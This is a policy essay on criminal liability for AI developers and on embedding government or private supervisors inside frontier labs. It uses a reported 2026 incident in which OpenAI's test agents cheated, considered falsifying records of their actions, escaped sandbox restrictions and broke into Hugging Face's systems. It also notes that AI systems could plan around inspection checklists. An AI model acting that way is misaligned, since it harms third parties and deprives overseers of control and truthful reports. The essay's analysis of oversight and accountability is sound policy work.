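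Suppose a salesman at a large insurer lies to customers to bring in more business. The prosecutor must prove that he committed fraud intending to benefit the insurer or its clients, but does not have to prove that a director knew about it. The insurer is then guilty unless it shows, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

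Slabe's version for AI requires that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed that system. Deployment includes internal use, so the offence would cover OpenAI's research prototype. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of persuasion reversed.

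This is a bigger step from the British model than it first appears. Section 199 always involves a person who commits fraud with a guilty mind, which the company fails to prevent, whereas under Slabe's offence there may be no wrongdoer other than the company. He also cites the federal crime behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. That example has a similar limitation because the crime requires a *wilful* failure.

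A closer precedent is Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It requires employers to protect workers and the public from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer that falls short commits a crime even if nobody meant any harm. If a factory's boiler explodes, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

### When executives answer personally

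Slabe's offence would apply only to companies. He relies on two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs to argue that American law can punish people for harm they neither did nor knew about.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small Buffalo drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines. He had taken no part in the shipments. The five-to-four majority reasoned that the people running the business could protect the public from bad drugs, while the public could not protect itself.

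The Supreme Court applied the idea to a far larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses, then in another, and wrote to him. He relied on subordinates to fix the problem, and the inspectors found signs of rats again when they returned to the second warehouse. The Court held that an executive is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so, unless he was powerless to prevent it.

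Park's position might resemble that of an AI executive who hears about a problem with the company's test environments, leaves it to the security team, and later learns that the agents have escaped again. But Park was fined only $250 in total, and prison sentences under the doctrine have been rare and short. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a national salmonella outbreak, without requiring proof of a guilty mind. A court might not accept a ten-year sentence on the same basis.

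The doctrine also applies only where a statute allows it. The food and drug law of 1938 required no guilty mind for these offences. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does require one, and judges could not drop that requirement for AI executives. Congress would have to write the responsibility of executives into a new law. Published accounts of the Hawley and Murphy bill don't make clear whether it does this, despite Murphy's remark about prison. If it doesn't, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive's own conduct and state of mind met the requirements of the offence.

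Florida's attorney general has already sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Dickinson Wright, but the case is civil, not criminal.

### Attempts in Canada and Italy

Two other countries have tried to write crimes of this kind specifically for AI. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Section 39 would have criminalized making an AI system available for use, without lawful excuse, while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to an individual or substantial damage to an individual's property, or while being reckless about this. This provision would have applied only if the harm or damage occurred. The section would also have covered people who released a system intending to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss.

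The maximum fine for a company was 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, that would be 1 billion dollars, compared with the EU's maximum of 600 million. An individual could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. The bill also created a lesser offence of breaking the act's safety requirements, against which a company could defend itself by proving due diligence.

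The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so no court interpreted it. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not made its prototype available outside the company and Hugging Face is a company rather than an individual.

Italy took a different approach in Article 24 of Law 132 of 2025, which told the government to create one or more crimes of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The crimes could be committed intentionally or negligently. They would require a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, but no actual injury. A company that failed to adopt such measures could therefore commit an offence if its AI agent nearly shut down a hospital before staff stopped it.

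The same article told the government to spell out when people and companies are responsible for AI offences, taking into account how much control they actually had over the system. The law came into force in October 2025 and gave the government twelve months to act by decree. Article 24 creates no crime by itself, so prosecutors cannot charge anyone under it until a decree defines one.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each proposal

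Congress cannot punish past conduct with a new crime, so the three American proposals could not apply to what happened in July 2026, only to later incidents like it. The table assumes that each proposal was law in May 2026 and that the published facts are proven.

| Proposal | What a prosecutor must prove | Possible defendants | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis's rule | The agents deliberately entered systems without permission, and OpenAI controlled them and benefited from what they did | OpenAI | The agents had escaped its control, and it gained nothing |
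| AI Agent Accountability Act, as developer | OpenAI knew or had reason to know that its agents could hack, and had no reasonable safeguards | OpenAI, and perhaps executives | The safeguards were reasonable for the time |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, as operator | OpenAI knowingly ran the agents and was reckless about the damage | OpenAI, and perhaps staff who kept the tests going | The people who made the decisions did not see the risk |
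| Slabe's offence | OpenAI built and used the system, which caused harm above the threshold | OpenAI only | It took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence |

Under Diamantis's rule, the agents' messages would be the prosecution's best evidence. The agents were trying to avoid disqualification for cheating and looked into falsifying records of their actions. In a human hacker, that would be good evidence of a guilty mind. OpenAI could reply that text in a log is not a state of mind, but under the rule a court would infer one from behaviour, and there was plenty of behaviour to consider.

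Control and benefit would be harder to prove. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, made its test results less useful by cheating, and then attacked its research network, so OpenAI could fairly claim to be one of the victims. The prosecutor would answer that OpenAI set the task, supplied the computers and could have switched them off at any time, and that it benefits from training agents to finish difficult tasks even when one of them uses improper methods.

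Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, prosecutors could easily show that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The trial would be about the safeguards. OpenAI could point to its sandboxes, its monitoring tool and the repairs it made in July. Prosecutors would cite its decisions to let the test run on after the June alert and to resume cyber testing so soon after the July shutdown.

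OpenAI might add that its competitors were no better, since Anthropic and Meta later found unnoticed intrusions of their own. Courts have long been wary of this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had radios. Hardly any tugs on that coast had them, but the appeals court held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a civil case, however, and a jury may hesitate to convict a company of a crime for doing what the rest of its industry did.

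The charge against OpenAI as an operator has a different weakness, because the staff who knew about the message board in June were not the leaders who restarted testing in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew and treat it as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been reluctant to go so far, and the method suits knowledge better than recklessness, because combining what employees knew does not show that any of them decided to take a risk. For example, one employee may know that a bridge is cracked while another, unaware of the crack, sends a lorry over it.

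Slabe's offence avoids the problem because the prosecutor does not have to prove anyone's state of mind. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the break-in. The prosecutor's difficulty would be the threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. If Congress borrowed the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, the break-in would fall far below it. If it borrowed the $5,000 loss that allows a victim to sue under the hacking statute, the cost of Hugging Face's investigation would almost certainly be enough. Slabe says that a criminal court should be able to judge whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, so he must have a fairly low figure in mind.

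OpenAI would then have to explain in public why it let the June test continue. Slabe counts this among the main benefits of his proposal, and he has a point, because the outside investigators' terms had kept them from examining that question.

### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Causation is simple to prove in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's agents did everything themselves on OpenAI's computers. It is much harder to prove when a person misuses a model. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with the help of a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend with a chemistry degree. The developer will say that the terrorist would have succeeded without the chatbot, and the prosecutor cannot test that claim by repeating the plot without it.

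American courts take seriously the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. The Supreme Court held that the dealer was liable for the death only if the man would have lived without the heroin, and that it was not enough for the heroin to have contributed.

Congress can avoid that result by writing a looser test into the statute. Slabe seems to want one, though his outline is inconsistent. His first element requires the system to have caused the harm, while the defence he proposes also mentions "materially assisting or encouraging" it, and elsewhere he writes of systems that "materially contributed". That last wording would make the terrorist case much easier to prosecute. It would also make developers answer for crimes that strangers chose to commit, so much would depend on whether the defence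 of reasonable precautions worked. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, there may be a complete record of what it told the terrorist, an advantage that prosecutors lack in poisoning or pollution cases.

### Making the company prove its care

Reversing the burden of proof would let a jury convict a company that it thinks was as likely to have been careful as not. Many people will find that hard to accept in a criminal court, even though a company cannot go to prison. Slabe replies that the burden should fall on whoever has the evidence, which is the company, because it knows how it built and tested its system.

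Courts have accepted reversed burdens of proof. In 2002, England's Court of Appeal upheld the one in the Health and Safety at Work Act. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed New York to make a murder defendant prove extreme emotional disturbance, which would have reduced the crime to manslaughter. But New York still had to prove that Patterson had killed someone intentionally. Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove only that the company's system did harm, which could happen even if the company was blameless. The Court said in *Patterson* that there are limits to how much of a crime a legislature can turn into a defence, and this offence could test those limits.

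*Park* offers a compromise. An executive who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of it, and the government must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. This is a lighter burden than Slabe describes, which is that the officer must show he was powerless. An AI statute could treat precautions the same way. The company would have to produce its test results and security records, as Slabe's argument about evidence calls for, and the prosecution would still have to prove that the precautions were inadequate. There would be fewer convictions, but they would be easier to defend.

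Neither arrangement helps a company that does not know what counts as reasonable, and there is no settled standard for keeping an agent in a sandbox. Slabe thinks a responsible developer "would have little to worry about", but without official guidance, developers would learn what is reasonable from verdicts. The British government must publish guidance on preventing fraud, which gives companies a rough idea of what is expected, but the defence can still fail. In 2018 Skansen, an interiors firm with about 30 employees, told a London jury that its ordinary policies and controls were adequate for a business of its size, and the jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery.

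### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer. If the model then breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the prosecutor has to choose between the original developer, whoever altered the model, and whoever ran it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Washington panel in October thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties have modified a model. The speakers also warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because an agent did something unlawful.

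Publishing the weights would count as deployment under Slabe's offence, since he includes public release. It is less clear whether a model that strangers have retrained is still the system the developer deployed. If it is, the developer may be answerable for changes it never saw and could not prevent, and its safest course would be to stop publishing weights. If it is a new system, a developer could publish something very dangerous and let the blame fall on whoever changes it first.

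The best reply is to judge the developer on what it did before it published the weights, when it still had control. It could have removed dangerous material from the training data and hired people to strip out the safeguards and test what the model would then do. If the results were alarming, the reasonable precaution was to keep the weights private. A developer that took both steps and found nothing serious should have a defence if someone later makes the model dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw.

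The person who ran the altered model could face charges as an operator under the Hawley and Murphy bill if the police could find him. The developer can't shut down a copy running on someone else's hardware, possibly in another country, or hand over its logs, as it can for an agent on its own servers.

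## Government supervisors working inside AI companies

Supporters of embedded supervision want a permanent team of public employees inside each frontier developer. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. A supervisor would already be at the company, whereas a prosecutor usually arrives after the damage and has to reconstruct what the staff knew.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, even a supervisor with no special knowledge of AI could have read the June alert, sat in on the July discussions about restarting tests, and asked whether the agents' message board was gone.

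### Information and discretion

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision by two powers. Supervisors can obtain private information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff of any rank. They can also decide case by case how to respond to what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or, at the extreme, revoking a licence.

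The two powers depend on each other. A company has little reason to be frank with an official who has no power to act. Even with the power to demand any document, an official has to decide which ones are worth requesting. Wills adds that supervisors can use their discretion to reward honesty, by going easier on a company that brings its problems to them.

Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. This requirement resembles the charter in the Sanders and Casar bill, but the burden could start much lighter. Supervisors would at first collect regular reports and spread good safety practices among developers. They would step in more forcefully only if they found serious risks. Wills thinks this gradual approach suits a field in which many of the worst dangers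 are still speculative.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. It argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to establish, since even the oldest American frontier AI law, California's SB 53, has been in force for less than a year.

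Banks and nuclear plants get especially intensive supervision. It is continuous, so supervisors receive information every day or week through data feeds, reports and routine meetings, and occasionally investigate one subject in more depth. It is also dedicated, meaning the same people follow one firm long enough to know what a normal week there looks like.

Embedding government supervisors in companies is expensive, so it makes sense only where an accident could do great damage and there are few firms to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and in 2014 only eight bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) received the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision. Perhaps three to six American companies train frontier AI models, so the number of firms seems easily small enough, at least for now.

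### Why fixed rules may not be enough

Companies can prepare for a test they know about in advance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. A supervisor who can ask for any evidence at any time makes such preparation harder. It is uncertain how often AI developers would try to cheat, though OpenAI's agents were already doing so before the July break-in.

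Large companies are also hard to understand from outside. An official who visits a big bank once a year may spend much of the visit finding out who does what. At frontier AI developers, even the engineers don't fully understand how the models work. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor core will suffer damage, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Without one, legislatures will struggle to write good rules and supervisors will struggle to judge safety, though supervisors can change their minds more quickly.

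A rule can also go out of date within months. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses California's SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned about a question before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

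Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the large developers as companies, whatever models they are training. They take no position on what duties those companies should have, so they can't be counted as supporters of supervision. But they also argue that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect, which is a reason to watch the work as it happens. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) uses similar reasoning to support private evaluators.

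The use of embedded inspectors in other industries is weaker evidence for putting them in AI companies than supporters sometimes suggest. Governments may have put inspectors in nuclear plants because nuclear accidents frighten voters, whether or not the inspectors justify their cost.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Most sites have had at least two. The inspectors are federal employees, but they work at the plant in an office that the owner must provide rent-free.

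A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and checking the instruments. The inspector then attends the plant's morning meeting and reads the new entries in the corrective action programme, a database where staff record problems, from a leaking pump to a missing signature. Later in the week, the inspector might watch operators test an emergency generator, or follow a cooling system's pipes to check that every valve is in the right position. Some checks take place at night or at weekends.

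Federal regulations give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of a regular plant employee, once they have passed the security and radiation controls. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can examine the company's records as well as its equipment, but they do not run the plant. They can point out a mistake to the operators, but an order to shut down a reactor has to come from the agency.

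Resident inspectors report to a manager in one of the NRC's regional offices. They also tell the plant's managers what they find so the company can fix problems quickly. The NRC grades findings by their importance to safety and publishes most of its inspection reports, usually every quarter, so people who live near a reactor can read about its faults. The agency has generally reassigned inspectors after seven years at most, to reduce the risk that they grow too close to the staff they watch.

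### Examiners at large banks

Bank examiners spend much more of their time on documents. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own the biggest American banks, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks themselves. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest holding companies.

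*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how examiners supervise large banks. Most of the work is reading reports, many of which a bank already produces for its own managers. Examiners also meet the people who run a line of business or control its risks, and ask how they came to accept a particular decision. Sometimes they examine one subject in depth. They mainly judge whether the bank has a sound process for managing risk, and review individual loans only when they have reason to doubt what the bank has told them.

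The law allows national bank examiners to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. They report to their own agency, which tells the bank's management or directors what they must fix and can follow up with a formal order or a fine. Most of these exchanges are secret, unlike the NRC's reports, and the bank may not publish them without permission. Secrecy makes bankers more willing to talk, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the examiners are doing their job.

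A supervisor at OpenAI or Anthropic could borrow from both routines. The supervisor might start the day with overnight alerts from the company's monitoring tools, as the nuclear inspector starts with the control-room log. The supervisor would also read new entries in the incident database and attend the meetings where managers decide whether to start a training run or give agents more freedom. Every few months, the whole team might examine one subject, such as how well the company's sandboxes keep agents off the internet.

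*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that these older systems dealt with slower technologies within one country, and with risks that people could mostly describe in advance and undo. Regulators can close a failed bank and repay its depositors over a weekend, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them. A developer facing a stop order might also move its work abroad. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can read the inspector's checklist and plan around it.

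### Whether supervisors need a desk in the building

Nuclear inspectors have to be at the plant because the valves and pumps they inspect are there. Bank records are easier to examine remotely, and British regulators generally supervise banks without stationing people in them, although the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long kept examiners inside the largest American banks. Most of the evidence at an AI developer consists of code, logs and messages, so continuous access to those records probably matters more than having supervisors permanently on site.

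Tests that need access to a model's weights are an exception. Supervisors should run them on the company's premises so that the government does not hold a second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

Officials who work remotely can miss some concerns, because an engineer who is uneasy about an experiment may mention it over lunch and never put it in writing. But the alert of 27 June was already in OpenAI's systems, and an official could have read it from anywhere.

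### Government examiners under the ARI framework

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, set out a detailed design for the United States in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spend at least 100 million dollars a year on training. They would have to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards. The standards would address five kinds of risk:

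- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control and other dangers from a model's autonomy

Federal examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Some would test models. A separate standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, would examine how the company works. ARI wants both because each can catch what the other misses. A test may show that a model has become dangerous and the company has done nothing about it, while an examination may show that the company never ran the test.

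Licensed private verifiers could later take over some of the checks on whether companies follow their frameworks. The government would always do some of these checks itself, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants mandatory government review and has said outside audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

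Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, with an extra report within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems use without human direction and the share of the AI systems' work that a person checks. These figures should be fairly easy to audit. If the share of work checked by a person fell from half to a twentieth in three months, a supervisor would know to ask about it. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for truthful disclosures alone.

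The examiners would have to report an imminent risk of severe harm at once. They could not halt a model themselves, but senior officials named in the statute could then issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, or if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a provisional order can last 45 days without an ordinary court challenge. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

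### Whole-Lab Inspection

A more radical proposal would let in foreign officials as well. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, suggests that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier developers of both countries, so each government could check that the other was keeping to an agreed slowdown. It calls this Whole-Lab Inspection.

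Inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. With this access they could check whether companies were obeying detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems that do research by themselves, a cap on how long agents may work unattended, or restrictions on the skills a company may train. They could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each one is for. To find secret projects, the two governments would compare the chips that manufacturers had sold with the chips that known projects were using, and look for unexplained data centres in satellite images and electricity records.

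One objection to embedding inspectors is that they would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and governments can bribe insiders or hack the companies. That is probably true of many ideas, but an inspector could learn more than a thief, who gets only what he can reach and may misunderstand it. The inspector could read the entire code repository and ask the engineer to explain it.

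The commentary also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. That precedent supports admitting a rival's inspectors, but not giving them this much access. Under the New START treaty, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. An inspector who has to decide whether a training run is permitted research needs to learn how the run works.

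The proposal is still useful because it doesn't depend on new technology. Other plans for verifying a slowdown rely on devices that would monitor chips without revealing company secrets, and those devices are not yet robust against a determined state. Inspectors could start much sooner if both governments wanted them.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use a narrower power under the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model when it cannot tell from the documents it requested whether the provider is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks the Act's usual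 fines.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. This gives European officials much of the information and discretion that Wills describes, but not continuous access. They would request access for a stated purpose and a limited time, and would not read OpenAI's alerts day to day. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so an internal research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face may well fall outside them.

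### How many supervisors a government would need

If the United States modeled its teams on the Federal Reserve's and placed 15 to 20 people at each of five AI companies, it would need 75 to 100 supervisors. Other ways of estimating the number give very different results.

| Basis for the estimate | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at a nuclear site | 2 for each of 5 companies | 10 |
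| Federal Reserve teams at large banks, 2014 | 15 to 20 for each of 5 companies | 75 to 100 |
| Testers for each of ARI's five risks | 12 for each risk at each of 5 companies | 300 |
| All resident examiners at JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | About 110 for each of 5 companies | 550 |

The nuclear figure is too low for AI because resident inspectors rely on specialists who visit from regional offices, and on rules and measurements that AI lacks. The JPMorgan figure includes examiners from both the Federal Reserve and the OCC at the country's largest bank, which had about 260,000 employees, far more than a frontier developer.

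The estimate for testers uses a figure from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that an intensive audit could need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. A government could manage with fewer than 300 if the same biologists tested every company's models in turn. But ARI wants both testers and supervisors, who do different jobs.

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems in fields such as aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity, and concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They call this a rough first estimate, which they made by scaling the staff of other regulators to an American AI industry worth about $25 billion. The industry has grown a great deal since then. They also assumed that officials would do the most sensitive work themselves, especially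 tests that involve looking inside a model or could reveal how to build a weapon, while private firms would handle more routine audits.

The US government has nothing close to this capacity. Its testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives 10 million dollars a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would pay for 100 supervisors only if each cost at most 100,000 dollars a year, including office space, computers and pension. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, roughly the number in the estimate based on the Federal Reserve. However, they research and test models and have no legal power to supervise companies.

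Money should not be the main obstacle. If each supervisor cost $400,000 a year in pay and support, 100 of them would cost $40 million. That is four times CAISI's budget but only $8 million for each of five companies, and Congress could require the companies to pay it. Banks already pay the OCC for their supervision, and nuclear operators pay most of the NRC's costs.

### Whether government can find the experts

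Even a government with enough money might not find enough people. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and that most researchers who could evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build them. The British institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000. Ordinary US civil-service pay is capped a little below $200,000. Frontier developers often advertise base salaries above $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary.

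Wills thinks that public service and real decision-making authority would attract some talented people despite the lower pay. ARI would also use the special hiring and pay rules available to national laboratories. Other technical regulators manage to recruit specialists. According to Stein and colleagues, specialists make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

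Not every supervisor would need to know how to train a frontier model. Some would have to understand the tests, but others could find out whether staff passed an alert to the right manager or whether anyone had authority to stop a run. A good accident investigator or bank examiner could do that after some training. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use AI agents to search company records. This would save time, but people would still have to check the important findings. The outside investigators of the July break-in used agents in the same way and found them often unreliable.

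People with good jobs elsewhere will also hesitate to join an agency if they expect to lose their post when the politics change. In Washington, CAISSI recently found a director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days, according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member who worked on the administration's AI strategy. A successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. Higher salaries would not have prevented this turnover.

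### Whether it gives the president too much power

Officials who attend a company's meetings will know its plans and weaknesses. A president could use that knowledge to threaten a developer whose chief executive had criticised him, or to help a competitor. Wills accepts that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions.

Events in 2026 made this worry more concrete. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. *What Should Be Done* describes the result as a licensing system in all but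 name, in which not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get permission.

The government's technical experts have also moved closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November AP reported that officials at CAISSI, which had stopped publishing its research, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring CAISSI more influence and money. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence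 Force*.

Supporters of supervision can answer that the administration did all this without a supervision law. A statute could limit the president by stating who may act, on what evidence, and how soon a court must review the decision. It would also need to bar officials from using other powers for the same purpose, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. Otherwise a president could still use export controls in addition to the new supervisors.

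Congress could also make the supervisors more independent of the White House. Eastland and Cook report that in July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and resemble FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. That might protect companies from the president, but it would give them more say in setting their own standards.

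It is easier to defend giving supervisors broad access to information than giving them the power to halt a model. Congress could let supervisors see almost everything, within the constitutional limits on searches, while leaving any order to halt a model to senior officials who must justify it in court. ARI's framework comes close to this. Supervisors could still harass one company with excessive questions while leaving its rival alone. Bank regulators often examine the same subject at several banks at once, mainly to find risks the banks share. Requiring AI supervisors to do this regularly would make it easier to see when they were treating one company differently.

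## Private evaluators inside AI companies with a duty to tell government

Some people who want outsiders working inside frontier developers prefer private evaluators to government employees. The evaluators would warn officials of serious dangers, and only the government could order a company to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily begun to let evaluators in, but neither has announced any duty for them to tell the government what they find. Bills in Congress would add that duty.

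Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, wants private evaluators to investigate incidents and report to the government, which might otherwise overreact by imposing export controls or sending in the National Security Agency. Between incidents, a few of them would stay at each developer, where they could read its internal messages and logs, eat in its cafeteria and ask to speak to its executives. He wants them to watch the company as well as its models, because a bad decision about how to set up a training run can be dangerous long before any release.

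### Why Leicht prefers private staff to officials

Leicht gives four reasons, beginning with competence. He thinks the US government lacks the people for the job, while organisations such as METR already do similar work and can hire quickly. The government's small testing centre keeps losing its directors, which supports his view. But private evaluators recruit from the same small pool of experts. Their advantage is that civil-service pay limits don't apply to them, and Congress could remove it by changing those limits.

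He also expects Commerce, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House to keep fighting over who runs AI policy. If Commerce built a team of expert supervisors and the Treasury then won, the team would be in the wrong department. A private organisation could work for whichever department won. The administration's reported plan to move senior testing officials from Commerce to the White House suggests he is right to worry.

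Third, evaluators already know the safety staff at the companies. Leicht imagines officials sitting down to lunch with a safety team, who pick up their pizza and leave. An engineer with doubts about an experiment may well say more to a former colleague than to a civil servant. The drawback, which Leicht accepts, is that evaluators who get on well with their hosts may be slow to criticise them.

His last reason is that embedding evaluators is too intrusive for government to do itself. He points out that the Chinese Communist Party places its people in private companies, and that Americans rightly object to this. Private evaluators would put some distance between the president and the companies, but how much depends on the rules. If officials could ask the evaluators anything at any time, a president who wanted to punish a developer would learn nearly as much from them as from his own staff.

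### From a phone call to a law

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress would pass one in time. He would start by having the White House announce that it wants evaluators inside the companies. The companies would probably agree, because they would fear something worse. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would sue while preparing to go public. When something went wrong, a senior official would phone the chief executive and ask the company to let the investigators in.

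The government could then sign agreements and contracts with the evaluators and turn some into federally funded research centres, which are private bodies that work mainly for the government. An industry body might set standards and choose who audits companies against them. Congress could eventually put the system into law, perhaps using language from the FRONTIER Act. Leicht leaves open whether the evaluators would stay private in the long run or become part of the government.

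Leicht admits that government by phone call is constitutionally doubtful and swaps one worrying concentration of power for another. An official who phones a company also need not give reasons or leave a record, so a court would find the request hard to review. The improvised demands that companies complained about in the summer of 2026 had the same fault. This matters more when the official asks the company to withdraw a model than when he asks for a report, and Leicht's plan allows for both.

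The White House has since taken something like his first step. It got the companies to promise in the September accord that they would use external auditors, and it set a deadline for hiring them.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic had already made a stronger promise. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down in improving their models, and he committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

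Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first evaluator on 18 September. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Faculty's staff are meant to observe models during training, question employees, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic is paying for the work but thinks pooled or government money should replace its own in the long term.

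METR's arrangement, which began in October, is further along. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company would rather show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

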